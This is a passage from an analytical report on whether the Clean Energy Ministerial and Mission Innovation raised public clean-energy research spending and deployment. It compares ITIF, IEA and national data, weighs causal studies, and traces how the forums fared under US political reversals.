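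Inflation makes a spending pledge easier to meet if the target isn't adjusted for rising prices. Norway's target, for example, was twice its baseline in kroner. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, a budget that doubles over five years can buy only about 81 percent more. ITIF removed this effect by stating all its figures in 2022 prices. It also converted them at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels between countries, while Mission Innovation charts members' spending at 2020 exchange rates. The choice of conversion rate doesn't affect a single country's percentage growth if the same rate is used for both years, but it does change each country's share of the total, and China's share is larger at purchasing power parity.

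China is the largest gap in the data. ITIF had no figures for China, India, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The Climate Policy Lab tried to fill such gaps from national documents. Myslikova explains in *Shining new light on global public investments in energy RD&D* that for China the Lab used public sources and, where it could not estimate a category from Chinese statistics, the government's reports to Mission Innovation. The Lab's count is therefore not a fully independent check on Mission Innovation's. For 2020, the Lab could not separate out Chinese spending on renewables and energy efficiency, which had come to nearly $2.5 billion and $0.5 billion in 2019.

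State-owned companies add to the uncertainty. IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* includes their research spending along with that of central governments, but the Lab leaves it out of its main figures for China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, where such companies are among the biggest spenders. The US figures are also less reliable than they appear. According to ITIF, the United States, which has the largest budget in ITIF's table, stopped reporting to the IEA after 2015, so ITIF had to use data from the US Energy Information Administration.

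### The gap halfway through

The size of members' spending increase was in dispute before the first phase ended, probably because the estimates differed in coverage. In 2019 the chair of Mission Innovation's annual meeting announced that members were investing $4.6 billion a year above their baselines. IISD reported that the forum's own evaluation gave the same figure. ITIF checked it against the IEA's database and found an increase of only $2.6 billion between 2015 and 2018. Spending fell from just over $20 billion in 2015 to $19.7 billion in 2016, then rose to $22.7 billion by 2018. Both estimates were far below the $9 billion increase that a steady path to doubling would have required by then.

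ITIF blamed the gap on partial baselines and called them a "sleight of hand". But a partial baseline mainly inflates the percentage increase. It inflates the dollar increase only if a government cuts programmes outside the baseline or moves money from them to programmes inside it. Some members may have done so, since nine of them and the European Union spent less in 2018 than in 2015.

A simpler explanation is that the two totals cover different countries. ITIF's check covers the 16 countries and the European Union that belong to both Mission Innovation and the IEA, so it leaves out China. China accounts for $2 billion to $2.6 billion of the self-reported increase, depending on the year and the conversion method. The other members' reported increases also total $2 billion to $2.6 billion, which is no more than the IEA's data show. Those data include a 10 percent rise in US spending, or very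 roughly $0.7 billion, that the United States did not report to Mission Innovation. For the countries in both totals, the gap was probably well under $1 billion.

ITIF was still right that the announced increase looked better than it was, because China's fossil fuel research alone made up about a quarter of it.

### Norway and Chile

Mission Innovation lists both Norway and Chile as having doubled their spending, but ITIF's figures show both spending less in 2020 than in 2015. Mission Innovation gives Norway's baseline as 1.132 billion kroner, or about $140 million, and its target as 2.265 billion kroner. According to Poponi, the government later reported that it had far exceeded this target, raising spending from about $130 million to about $390 million. In ITIF's table, Norway's spending falls 1 percent, from $300 million to $297 million.

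According to Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities*, Norway counted only the budget of its Ministry of Petroleum and Energy, averaged over 2013 to 2015, and left out any clean energy research that other ministries paid for. This helps explain why its baseline is less than half of ITIF's figure for 2015, and a small baseline is easier to triple. Inflation and exchange rates could not account for the difference between a threefold rise and a slight fall.

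The rest seems to come from two very large projects. Norway attributed its success mainly to Longship, a full-scale demonstration of carbon capture, transport and storage, and to the floating wind farm Hywind Tampen. Norway reported $390 million for part of its budget, which is more than ITIF shows for the whole budget. Conversion methods may explain some of the difference, but ITIF's database most likely omits some of the money for these projects or assigns it to other years. ITIF's figures for 2021 and 2022, $355 million and $282 million, do not show a large increase either. Both counts may be accurate by their own rules. Norway committed a great deal of money to the two demonstration projects, but its broader research budget may hardly have grown.

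Chile's figures are too small to be conclusive, because one grant for a pilot plant could determine whether its spending doubled or halved. Mission Innovation gives a baseline of $4.186 million and a target of $9 million, whereas ITIF reports a fall from $13 million to $6 million. In Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities*, the Chilean government acknowledged that it had no official definition of clean energy research and said it would count all low-emission energy.

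The other members on Mission Innovation's list did increase their spending. By ITIF's count, it rose 56 percent in Canada, 54 percent in the Netherlands and 15 percent in Japan. Only the United Kingdom doubled its spending by both methods. Its target in Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities* was more than £400 million for 2020–21, twice its average for 2013 to 2015. The British government included nuclear power and carbon capture in its count but left out spending by Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The United Kingdom also started from a low level, and even after doubling, it was spending 0.049 percent of GDP, 13th of the 20 in ITIF's table.

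### What the members delivered

The members together raised their clean energy research budgets by between a quarter and two fifths in five years, and one of them doubled its whole budget on time. The higher figure of 60 percent covers only the parts of their budgets that 18 governments chose to count, and it excludes the United States. In ITIF's data, the members needed to add about $21 billion a year to keep the promise and added less than $6 billion. They had only promised to "seek to" double their budgets, so a government that tried and failed had not strictly broken its promise. But it still failed as a spending pledge, because nearly all the signatories missed the target.

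Extra research spending can be useful even if it falls short of a target. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) cites evaluations of several long-running US energy research programmes, which found benefits to the US economy worth at least three times their cost. If the additional spending since 2015 does nearly as well, members will have gained from it. Gallagher and Myslikova made a weaker argument for success, citing falls in cost between 2015 and 2020 of 57 percent for one common type of solar panel and 24 percent for offshore wind power. They credited economies of scale as well as targeted investment. Research that began after 2015 is unlikely to have reached mass production in time to explain much of those reductions.

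Mission Innovation did improve the data. It reports that several members shared their research budgets internationally for the first time because of the initiative. But some members had promised to double spending that they could not yet measure well, and Myslikova found that they were still setting up systems to track it after the first phase had ended.

### Spending since 2020

The second phase has no new spending target. Besides making the softer pledge of 2021, members only recognised an IEA estimate that governments would need to provide at least $90 billion by 2026 to demonstrate the technologies for decarbonising energy by 2050, and they did not divide this sum among themselves. ITIF wanted a much stricter commitment, under which members would increase their spending at least twice as fast as their economies grew until it reached 0.1 percent of GDP, and governments that refused would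 have to leave.

Two members, Spain and France, more than doubled their budgets, but only after 2020. Spain, which had cut its spending by 19 percent in the first phase, raised it from $149 million in 2020 to nearly $1.2 billion in 2021. France's spending reached $4.8 billion in 2022. US spending stayed at about $9.2 billion. ITIF considered the 2022 data too incomplete for a meaningful total and had no figures for Brazil or Italy after 2020.

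The IEA's more recent figures cover the whole world and all energy research, including fossil fuels. The IEA estimates that government spending grew by an average of 10 percent a year for seven years, peaked in 2023, fell in 2024, and fell another 2 percent in 2025, to $55 billion. Seven years of growth at that rate is almost a doubling, but it doesn't establish that members reached Mission Innovation's goal, even two or three years late, because the total includes countries that never joined, state-owned companies in China and large subsidies for demonstration plants. Some of the growth also depends on how the European Union keeps its accounts.

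In 2026 the IEA raised its figure for the EU budget's spending in 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion. The figure now includes all of the EU's contribution to the international fusion project ITER, its share of a hydrogen research partnership, and awards from the EU Innovation Fund, which the IEA assigns to earlier years once the contracts are final. Some of those awards support factories for early commercial products or pay companies for hydrogen they will produce later. The revision added $6.3 billion to a single year, more than the annual increase that Mission Innovation reported for its whole first phase. A revision of this size can change which members appear to have raised their budgets.

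The IEA estimates that the United States cut its federal energy research budget by 8 percent in 2025. It based this estimate on public sources, not on figures the US government reported to it. The United States also paused or cancelled some budgeted spending while officials reviewed research priorities, which left some researchers and project developers short of money. The IEA thinks the cut may be temporary, with some funds moving to new priorities.

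Europe spent $19 billion on energy research in 2024, about 0.08 percent of its GDP, which is a larger share than in the United States or Japan. The IEA puts China at a similar level of spending, about 0.07 percent of its GDP, with state-owned companies providing a significant share. IEA member countries as a group spend about 0.05 percent, half the level of 1980, when oil shocks had made energy research urgent. Spain, France and Belgium have passed the 0.1 percent that ITIF proposed if their contributions to the EU budget are included.

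### Whether Mission Innovation caused the increase

Budgets rose after 2015, but they might have risen without Mission Innovation. *Energy Innovation Funding and Institutions in Major Economies* (Meckling, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to assess this. It examines public energy research between 2000 and 2018 in China, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and compares three possible reasons for governments to spend more: an economic crisis, cooperation through Mission Innovation, and competition with China in clean technology.

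Researchers assembled one data set on research funding in China, India and the IEA's member countries, and another on 57 public institutions for energy innovation. Across all eight economies except India, total funding grew from $10.9 billion in 2001 to $20.1 billion in 2018. The share for "new clean" energy, which covers renewables, hydrogen fuel cells, efficiency and storage, rose from 46 to 63 percent, according to the University of Cambridge. This came at the expense of nuclear power, whose share fell from 42 to 24 percent. Fossil fuels kept roughly the same share, largely because China's spending on them rose from $90 million to almost $1.7 billion.

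Meckling and colleagues found that participation in Mission Innovation was associated with a sudden change in the growth of clean energy funding, while competition with China was associated with a gradual one. The University of Cambridge reported significant increases in funding for new clean and nuclear energy for at least three years after the launch. UC Berkeley's press release about the article, *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation*, calls participation in the forum and Chinese competition the "strongest drivers" of new clean energy funding. The article's abstract is more careful and mostly describes associations.

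The researchers also had reasons to reject two familiar explanations, oil prices and stimulus spending. Governments spent more on alternatives to oil after the price shocks of the 1970s, but clean energy research kept growing when oil prices fell after 2008. Stimulus spending after the financial crisis mostly benefited fossil fuels and nuclear power, and did not produce a statistically significant increase in new clean energy research.

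Competition with China is harder to rule out as an explanation. China's spending on clean technology research grew at double-digit rates in every year but one between 2003 and 2014, and governments elsewhere increasingly cited Chinese competition as a reason for their own programmes. The researchers date China's arrival as a major force across clean technologies to 2014, a year before Mission Innovation began. If other governments took a year or two to budget for a response, the increase would have coincided with the forum's launch. Competition did not always raise spending, however. After Chinese manufacturers drove American and European solar companies into bankruptcy, those economies invested less in solar research for several years, according to Meckling's column in Cipher, *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022).

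All eight economies joined Mission Innovation at the same time, so within this group it is hard to separate the effect of membership from the effects of anything else that changed at the end of 2015, including the Paris Agreement. Because the eight governments were responding to the same conference, they are also closer to one observation than to eight. Comparing members with non-members would help, but no large group of similar countries stayed out. ITIF estimated in 2019 that members accounted for about 80 percent of the world's public spending on clean energy research.

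Governments also chose whether to join, and one that already planned to expand its energy research took little risk in promising to do so and had much to gain from announcing it in Paris. Norway, for example, had published its carbon capture strategy in October 2014, more than a year before the launch, and was already studying sites for a full-scale plant. Longship, its full-scale carbon capture project, later became one of the two main reasons it could report success. China's growth after 2015 may also have been largely a continuation of earlier growth. Its reported spending rose from $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion in three years, or about 18 percent a year, but double-digit growth had been normal for the previous decade.

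US spending rose by 36 percent between 2015 and 2020 in ITIF's table, although the government did not report to the forum for much of that time. Belgium, which was not a member, raised its spending by 66 percent, more than any member except the United Kingdom, but returned to its 2015 level a year later. Belgium is only one small country with a volatile budget, but its case shows that a large increase could happen without the pledge.

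A rough comparison with earlier growth does not clearly show how much of the increase to credit to Mission Innovation. The figures from Meckling and colleagues imply that spending on all energy research grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2001 and 2018, and spending on new clean energy research by about 5.6 percent. Five more years at those rates would mean increases of 20 and 31 percent. ITIF's 27 percent is between the two, and the Climate Policy Lab's 40 percent is above both. But the years 2001 to 2018 include three years of Mission Innovation, so they are not a clean baseline. ITIF notes that public energy research budgets had peaked in 2012 and were declining before the launch. Someone forecasting in 2015 from the most recent years would have expected little or no growth, and so would have credited Mission Innovation with much more of the increase.

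The study's data end in 2018, so the increase lasting "at least three years" continued to the end of the data, and the researchers could not tell whether it lasted until the 2020 deadline. Not every large economy shared in the increase. In the IEA data that ITIF examined, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were spending significantly more in 2018 than in 2015, but France and South Korea were spending less. The definitions differ somewhat, and the group can show a significant increase without one in every country. Still, an average effect across eight economies can depend heavily on two or three of them.

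Smaller economies did not increase their funding significantly, according to Cipher, a publication supported by Mission Innovation's partner Breakthrough Energy. ITIF's table has a similar pattern, with some exceptions such as the Netherlands. None of the six members that cut their budgets was among the eight large economies. Free riding would produce roughly this pattern, since a small country's contribution makes little difference to the total.

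The best evidence that Mission Innovation raised spending is in government documents. The University of Cambridge reports that governments explicitly cited the initiative as their reason for expanding clean energy funding. Officials may have cited it to justify money they wanted anyway, but energy ministries compete with other ministries for funds, and a public commitment to double a budget by a certain year helps them make their case to the treasury. The pledge would also explain a sudden increase after 2015 better than gradual competition from China does. Mission Innovation probably brought some additional money in a few large economies, perhaps most clearly in the United Kingdom, but no published estimate separates that money from what governments would have spent without it. Since 2021, energy ministries seeking larger research budgets have had no target from the forum to cite.

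## Programme records: what the forums did for deployment

Governments created CEM to get clean technology into use, so the obvious way to measure its record is to count the efficient appliances in homes, the electric cars on the road and the power plants that didn't have to be built. CEM's accounts of its own work seldom include such figures, and when they do, the totals mostly cover things that governments and companies were already planning.

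### The promises of 2010

When ministers launched CEM's first 11 initiatives, the US Department of Energy gave figures for a few of them. It said that five, grouped as a Global Energy Efficiency Challenge, would together remove the need for at least 500 mid-sized power plants by 2030.

The Electric Vehicles Initiative (EVI) would help put its members on course to have at least 20 million electric vehicles by 2020. That would save about a billion barrels of oil over the decade, or about 11 days of world consumption. Another programme would bring better lighting to 10 million people without grid electricity within five years, and Italy had already transferred $10 million to pay for it.

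Other workstreams promised activities, which are much easier to deliver. Members of the International Smart Grid Action Network (ISGAN) would share experience and review each other's projects. The carbon capture group would write recommendations for the next ministerial, and the solar and wind group would build an online atlas of renewable resources and a training strategy. ISGAN has continued this kind of work. It still gives a yearly award, and the Clean Energy Ministerial's *Clean Energy Quarterly* (2025) lists three new ISGAN reports on making grids more flexible.

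The number of governments in a group was a poor predictor of how fast its technology spread. Thirteen joined the carbon capture group, but only Denmark, Germany, Japan and Spain joined the one on solar and wind. Solar power has since repeatedly grown faster than forecast, while carbon capture remains a small industry. China, which now makes most of the world's solar panels, did not join the solar and wind group and was not among the nine other governments that expressed interest in it.

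### Efficient appliances

The Super-efficient Equipment and Appliance Deployment initiative (SEAD) began with 13 governments. It planned to encourage more efficient products through manufacturer incentives, research funding and an international award, and to end the sale of the least efficient ones through minimum efficiency standards. Such standards can save a great deal of electricity. Once a government bans the sale of refrigerators that use more than a certain amount, the savings grow for years as households replace their old ones.

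SEAD gives officials toolkits and a place to exchange information, but it cannot set standards itself, so any saving depends on a national government's decision under its own law. The figure of 500 power plants was a forecast for all five efficiency initiatives "once fully implemented", with no separate figure for SEAD.

Checking that forecast would require listing the appliance standards that members adopted after 2010, estimating the electricity each one saved, and judging how much weaker or later it would have been without SEAD. The last step is the difficult one, because the United States, Japan and the European Union already had the staff and legal powers to keep tightening their rules. The United States had set federal appliance standards since the 1980s, Japan had run its Top Runner programme since the late 1990s, and the European Union had passed its ecodesign law in 2005. SEAD is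 more likely to have made a difference in countries with younger programmes, which could borrow a test method instead of developing one.

SEAD has at least survived. In August 2025 it organised an event on cooling at the Busan ministerial with the IEA, the Rocky Mountain Institute and the Cool Coalition, a network led by the UN Environment Programme. At the same ministerial, India raised the idea of a campaign for efficient air conditioners. Ten months later, officials were still discussing it as a potential campaign, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial's *2026 CEM Senior Officials' Meeting Key Takeaways* (2026). SEAD was meant for markets like air conditioning, so this is slow progress for an initiative in its sixteenth year.

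### Electric vehicles

Nine governments, including China, the United States, Japan and Germany, started the EVI. They agreed to run pilot programmes, pair up cities, cooperate on key technologies and share data on what worked. The target of 20 million vehicles came from an IEA estimate of what the members' national targets implied, so it was largely a sum of national plans, as was Mission Innovation's $15 billion baseline.

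The members missed their target of 20 million electric cars by 2020. The whole world had only about 10 million at the end of that year. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies, banks and other organisations, puts sales at 3 million in 2020, 6 million in 2021 and 10 million in 2022. The world therefore passed 20 million during 2022, about two years late.

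*10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a report by the British think tank ECIU, puts electric car deployment in 2024 at 40 percent above the IEA's 2015 projection. It expects the world to reach 100 million electric vehicles by 2027, three years before the deadline in a separate declaration at the Paris conference. The CEM associates itself with this growth in a brochure chapter titled "Accelerating the electric vehicle revolution". But the EVI was already five years old when the IEA made its projection. If the initiative had been having a steady effect, forecasters would already have seen it in the sales figures, and it would not explain why sales later exceeded the forecast.

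In 2025 electric cars made up 56 percent of new passenger car sales in China, 30 percent in Europe and 11 percent in the United States and Canada. China and the United States had both belonged to CEM's Electric Vehicles Initiative (EVI) from the start, with the same access to its data and advice. Southeast Asia reached 18 percent, although Indonesia is the only country there that belongs to CEM. Membership matters much less than national policy and car prices. The EVI may still have had some effect, because regions with low shares might have done even worse without it, but that effect must be small compared with the differences between regions.

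The initiative's most visible product is the *Global EV Outlook*, a yearly book of statistics that the IEA compiles with the support of EVI members. Other analysts use it, including the Energy Transitions Commission, which cites the 2026 edition for its country comparisons.

### The Global Lighting Challenge

The Clean Energy Ministerial (CEM) launched the Global Lighting Challenge in December 2015, during the Paris conference, to get 10 billion efficient lamps and fittings into use. Manufacturers, retailers and governments competed publicly by announcing how many LED lamps they would sell or install, and the campaign added up the promises. CEM describes the result as "challenge accepted – and surpassed" and as clear proof that it can mobilise public-private partnerships.

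The total is a poor measure of what the campaign achieved. CEM was counting commitments to its own campaign, and a commitment to sell a lamp is weaker evidence than an installed lamp. More importantly, LED lamps were already becoming much cheaper by 2015 and used a fraction of the electricity of the bulbs they replaced, so a manufacturer could pledge to sell hundreds of millions that it already expected to sell.

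Governments had begun to act as well. India started a national programme to buy LED lamps in bulk in January 2015, eleven months before the challenge, and the large orders sharply reduced the price it paid. Counting an existing programme like this toward an international total raises the total without leading to any more lamps being installed. The campaign may have persuaded some companies to aim higher or some governments to copy India sooner. Finding out would require comparing lamp sales in participating countries with sales in similar countries that stayed out, because the total of commitments does not measure the campaign's effect.

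### What drove solar, batteries and electric cars

The technologies that did spread quickly owed most to a few national policies and to Chinese factories. In 2000, Germany passed a law that guaranteed solar producers a high price for their electricity for 20 years, paid for through customers' electricity bills. The guaranteed market attracted manufacturers, above all in China, where companies had cheap credit and support from local and national governments. They built larger factories and learned to make panels for less. Lower prices made solar attractive in more countries, and the new orders lowered prices further.

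According to the Energy Transitions Commission, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent a year since 2010. At that rate, the price of a $100 module falls to about $33 after five years and $11 after ten. China now installs as much renewable energy as the rest of the world combined. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit calculates that fossil fuels met 68 percent of the growth in electricity demand in the decade before the Paris Agreement, and that renewables met 67 percent of the growth in the decade after it.

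Electric cars followed a similar path. China subsidised purchases from 2009 until the end of 2022, while its companies built up battery supply. In Europe, limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars forced manufacturers to sell more electric ones. Cheaper batteries then made new uses possible, such as electric trucks, which are beginning to sell in large numbers in China.

Some of the crucial policies came before CEM, and the forum never had money on the scale that subsidies required. The most important international link was trade. German households paid for the early solar panels, Chinese companies learned to make them cheaply, and buyers everywhere got the lower price. Germany and China did not need a joint programme for this, and later they were often in dispute over the trade. This resembles the theoretical case in which technology becomes cheap enough for states to adopt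 it out of self-interest, except that competition lowered the cost and no coalition had to agree on how to share the expense.

Subsidies and factories do not explain every success, and they have not solved every problem. Clean electricity met only about 40 percent of the growth in the world's total energy demand in 2025. Energy productivity, the economic output per unit of energy, is improving by about 3 percent a year, short of the 4 percent that governments agreed in 2023 to aim for. CEM's largest promise in 2010 was on efficiency. A forum may have the most left to do in this field, because it has many small markets and no single product that one country's factories can make cheap for everyone.

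### Mission Innovation's 221 demonstrations

The case for a forum should be stronger for technologies that are still expensive. In September 2022 Mission Innovation announced in Pittsburgh that its members would deliver 221 demonstration projects during the decade. A demonstration is a first plant at or near commercial size, built to test whether a technology works outside the laboratory and to find out what it costs. The announcement came with targets for individual Missions, and six of their figures add up to 221.

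| Mission | Included in the 221 | What members promised |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 100 | Hydrogen valleys "identified" by 2024 |
| Heavy industry | 50 | Large-scale demonstration projects by 2030 |
| Cities | 50 | A first group of cities that take a leading role |
| Shipping | 10 | Progress toward large ports that supply zero-emission fuels by 2030 |
| Carbon dioxide removal | 6 | Countries that each fund at least one project by 2025 |
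| Power | 5 | Grid demonstrations on five continents by 2024 |

If Mission Innovation reached its total this way, only 61 of the 221, those in industry, carbon removal and power, are demonstrations in the ordinary sense, and nearly half are hydrogen projects that only had to be identified to count.

A hydrogen valley is a region where producers, transport such as pipelines, and customers for hydrogen develop together, so that each has someone to trade with. Mission Innovation's *Clean Hydrogen Mission* reports that members had identified 37 in 2022 and 83, in 33 countries, by June 2023. *New report* (2026), from the Clean Hydrogen Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership with the hydrogen industry, counts 106 on the platform that tracks them.

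Only about 19 of the 106 valleys, or 18 percent, were operational in July 2026, up from 9 percent in 2024. Another 20 or so had passed the final investment decision, when the owners commit the money to build. If all of these open by 2030, the world will have about 39, compared with the Mission's goal of delivering at least 100 large ones. Most of the credit for the working valleys probably belongs to the governments and companies that paid for them, since the Mission offers workshops, a blueprint and surveys of research needs.

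Hydrogen is also expensive, which coordination cannot easily fix. When the Mission began, producing hydrogen by electrolysis cost $3 to $6 per kilogram. The Mission's goal was $2 by 2030, including transport and storage. In 2023 its advisers told it to change that goal, and it agreed to. For 2026 the Mission has shifted its focus to demand, because high production costs have kept buyers away.

The Mission on power made the most specific promise, which was to run existing grids on up to 80 percent wind and solar power by 2024 in five demonstrations, one per continent. In July 2023 it published a catalogue of 80 national pilot projects, some under way and some only planned, as its contribution to this goal. Mission Innovation's *The Mission* reports that a British government programme funded two British energy storage pilots in the catalogue's webinar series, and that a Brazilian pilot aims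 to replace diesel generators in remote parts of the Amazon. One webinar in the series presented a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency. The catalogue may help engineers find each other's results, but it does not add any pilots, and 80 small projects do not show that a whole grid can run on 80 percent wind and solar power.

Carbon dioxide removal has the widest gap between project and goal. Under Mission Innovation's *Carbon Dioxide Removal Mission*, several governments agreed to support demonstrations that each remove at least 1,000 tonnes a year. Six projects of the minimum size would remove 6,000 tonnes, or 0.006 percent of the Mission's goal of 100 million tonnes by 2030. Small plants are a sensible start for a new technology, and the governments also hoped for a tenfold increase in pilot tests and demonstrations between 2022 and 2025. That increase is hard to check because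 the Mission stopped updating its public map of projects in October 2024.

The Innovation Challenges, members' first-phase work, had also produced mainly designs, prizes and research calls. Mission Innovation lists among its achievements a compact unit that combines heating, cooling and energy storage, developed with two IEA research programmes, and a method that uses AI to speed up the search for new energy materials. Canada and Germany followed the materials work with a joint centre in 2021, a clear case of a topic discussed in the forum leading two governments to fund something together.

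In August 2025 Mission Innovation published a tenth-anniversary impact report, which its *MI-10* lists among the results of that year's ministerial. The technical advisers who found that the Missions had difficulty evaluating their impact also said that some Missions are thinly staffed. They called the Mission directors the "lynchpin", warned that a director's departure could cause problems, and suggested secondments, student interns and volunteers as extra help. They singled out a $175,000 advertising grant from LinkedIn to the industry Mission as a great achievement, which implies that the Mission's budget is too small to pay for many steel plants.

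### What ministers announced in Busan

Another way to judge CEM is by everything it produced in one year. The Clean Energy Ministerial (2025) announced "over 40 strong outcomes" from its sixteenth ministerial, which brought more than 1,000 people to Busan in August 2025. Its own list has 34 entries. Counting every new participant and report separately would bring the total above 40, so the difference is mostly due to the counting method.

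| Type of outcome | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, guides and analytical tools | 12 | 35% |
| Meetings, partnerships and progress on existing plans | 7 | 21% |
| New members of workstreams | 5 | 15% |
| New or proposed workstreams | 4 | 12% |
| Housekeeping (a new logo, the next host, a closure) | 3 | 9% |
| Awards | 2 | 6% |
| Declarations | 1 | 3% |
| Technical standards adopted | 0 | 0% |
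| Finance committed | 0 | 0% |
| Equipment installed | 0 | 0% |

The categories involve some judgement. A glossary of carbon management terms and a report on harmonising ecolabels are steps toward common standards, and one progress entry mentions consultations on an international agreement on carbon accounting for heavy industry. Moving all three to the standards row would bring that row to only 9 percent, and none of them is a finished standard. Two philanthropic foundations support CEM's work in Southeast Asia, but the list doesn't include the amounts.

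*Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (Yu, 2019) distinguishes a club's outputs from its outcomes for the wider energy system. Nearly everything on the Busan list is an output. This is partly because the list covers announcements ready in time for a three-day meeting, and projects such as geothermal plants take much longer to install. But older workstreams should have outcomes to report by now. The Investment and Finance Initiative closed in Busan after seven years, and CEM's account of its work describes exchanges between officials, analysis and technical help but gives no figure for any investment that followed.

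Some of the reports are practical. One tool lets officials calculate what it costs to make a solar panel in the United States, Germany, China, India, Vietnam and Australia, and how a policy would change that cost. It could save a lot of money for a government considering a subsidy for a solar factory. The larger plans consist of similar material. Twenty-eight members endorsed an agenda of more than 30 activities for electricity systems, and nine endorsed a plan for sustainable fuels whose 20 activities consist of "knowledge sharing, coalition building, publications, and awards".

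The heavy industry workstream probably has the most direct route to deployment. Governments buy very large amounts of steel, cement and concrete, and those that sign the workstream's procurement pledge promise to use that buying power to favour low-emission materials. Brazil signed in 2025. Such a pledge creates demand, and public contracts would show whether governments keep it.

### Why governments join, and what they do next

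If the forum hands out no money and compels nobody, governments must have other reasons to take part. Tosun and Rinscheid (2020), in *The Clean Energy Ministerial*, examined why Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates joined, and how far each took part in CEM's policy initiatives. They found that the five governments joined because they expected benefits from membership and because the United States was leading. The weight of each reason varied from country to country.

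Tosun and Rinscheid then looked at how participation changed over time. In Australia, Canada and China it rose and fell in what they call a proportionate way, meaning that the level of effort remained reasonable for the circumstances. Brazil and the United Arab Emirates each had isolated jumps or drops that were out of proportion. No government in the study did far too little for a long period, and Tosun and Rinscheid conclude that climate clubs discourage such "sustained policy under-reactions".

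This verdict on the forum is more favourable than the deployment figures suggest, but the study's design limits what it can support. It covers only five governments, all of which joined, so there is no comparison with similar governments that did not, and a country that cares enough to join might have stayed active anyway. Participation in CEM's initiatives also differs from deployment, since a ministry can send people to every workshop while the country's electricity supply hardly changes. The study is therefore better evidence that membership keeps officials engaged than that it changes what gets built.

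Unger (2026), of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam, takes a less favourable view of climate clubs in general and argues that they persistently fall short of their idealised potential. Both findings can be true, because a club may keep its members from losing interest and still achieve much less than its supporters hoped.

### Effects that are hard to count

Defenders can reply that counting cars and power plants misses how the forums work. Officials learn which policies have failed elsewhere, and engineers agree on measurement methods. The results later appear in a national law or a company's investment, usually without credit to the workshop where the idea came up. At their 2026 meeting in Brussels, CEM's senior officials similarly described its value as a platform for sharing lessons and turning priorities into practical cooperation.

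In March 2026 the Mission Innovation group on carbon removal published a common method for calculating the costs and lifetime emissions of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and tried it on projects in Japan, Australia, Canada and the United States. Without a shared method, one developer might leave out the emissions from the electricity it uses while another includes them, and a buyer could not compare their prices per tonne. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025* (2025) is formally an output of CEM's hydrogen initiative. It tracks an industry that grew from a handful of demonstration projects in 2021 to more than 200 committed investments. Governments and investors need that information whether or not the forum caused any of the growth.

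The forums also cost very little, so even a small effect could justify them. Worldwide sales of electric cars reached 21 million in 2025. If the EVI's advice had raised sales by 1 percent, some meetings and a statistical report would account for about 210,000 cars in that year. No regional comparison could detect an effect of this size, because the differences between China, Europe and North America are much larger.

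An effect too small to detect looks the same as no effect, and one could justify almost any international meeting, even a useless one, by its low cost. But standards and policy advice leave evidence that researchers could trace. A regulation may cite a test method, a ministry may copy the wording of another country's law, and officials can say in interviews what changed their minds. Such evidence would be strongest for countries that joined a workstream before writing their rules, and several are in that position now. The Philippines and Thailand, neither of them a CEM member, said in Busan that they wanted to draw up action plans for their power sectors with the forum's help.

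At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, a group of countries pledged to quadruple the use of sustainable fuels, and CEM is also the pledge's lead implementer. Progress towards the target can be checked against national statistics on fuel consumption, but it will be harder to say how much CEM contributed.

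## Case history: how the forums and the pledges fared under political shocks

The repeated reversals of US climate policy since 2001 offer a rough test of whether joint technical work survives political change better than pledges do. The United States has at various times signed or joined Kyoto, Copenhagen, Paris, CEM and MI, and a change of president usually strained its climate commitments all at the same time. Because the United States is only one country, how other governments reacted matters as much as what it did.

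### Kyoto and Copenhagen

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, before the United States, then the largest emitter, had ratified it. Other governments went ahead, and the protocol entered into force in 2005. All 36 countries that fully took part in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their caps, though nine had to buy emission credits abroad. Many of the caps were easy to meet because industry in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990. Canada, which was far above its cap, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no caps for the second period, which ended in 2020, and governments never negotiated a third.

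The Copenhagen pledges were national targets for 2020 with no legal force. The US pledged to cut emissions 17 percent from 2005 levels. Its emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below 2005 levels, partly because of the pandemic, so the country met a target that its government had stopped pursuing. US research spending also kept growing after the government stopped reporting it to MI. In both cases, the results depended more on domestic events than on the international pledge.

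### The first exit from Paris

On 1 June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement's rules, no party could give notice before November 2019, and withdrawal then took another year. The country was legally outside Paris for only 107 days, from 4 November 2020 until 19 February 2021, when President Joe Biden's decision to rejoin took effect. In practice the break was much longer, because the federal government had given up its emissions target in 2017. Membership lists for CEM and MI can likewise overstate a government's commitment.

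The energy ministers met in Beijing a week after Trump's announcement, and Rick Perry, the US energy secretary, attended. In 2018 the United States helped to launch CEM workstreams on nuclear power and carbon capture, both of which the administration liked. Both workstreams are still active. According to the Clean Energy Ministerial, the nuclear workstream planned a webinar on small reactors for July 2026, and the carbon capture workstream is drafting principles with oil companies and an insurance association to make carbon capture projects easier to insure.

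The administration treated MI's two promises differently. It stopped reporting its research budget and asked Congress for deep cuts to energy research, which Congress refused, but it kept taking part in the joint work. Mission Innovation's *United States* page lists American participation in the Innovation Challenges on smart grids, off-grid electricity and carbon capture, as well as up to $30 million of federal funding for carbon capture research, announced in November 2018. That funding was a US government programme, so its listing does not show that any other country took part.

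No other country left the Paris Agreement during the first US withdrawal. The other governments kept their emission pledges, and the United States stayed in both technology forums, so the episode does not clearly show that either kind of cooperation lasts better than the other.

### The second exit and the order of January 2026

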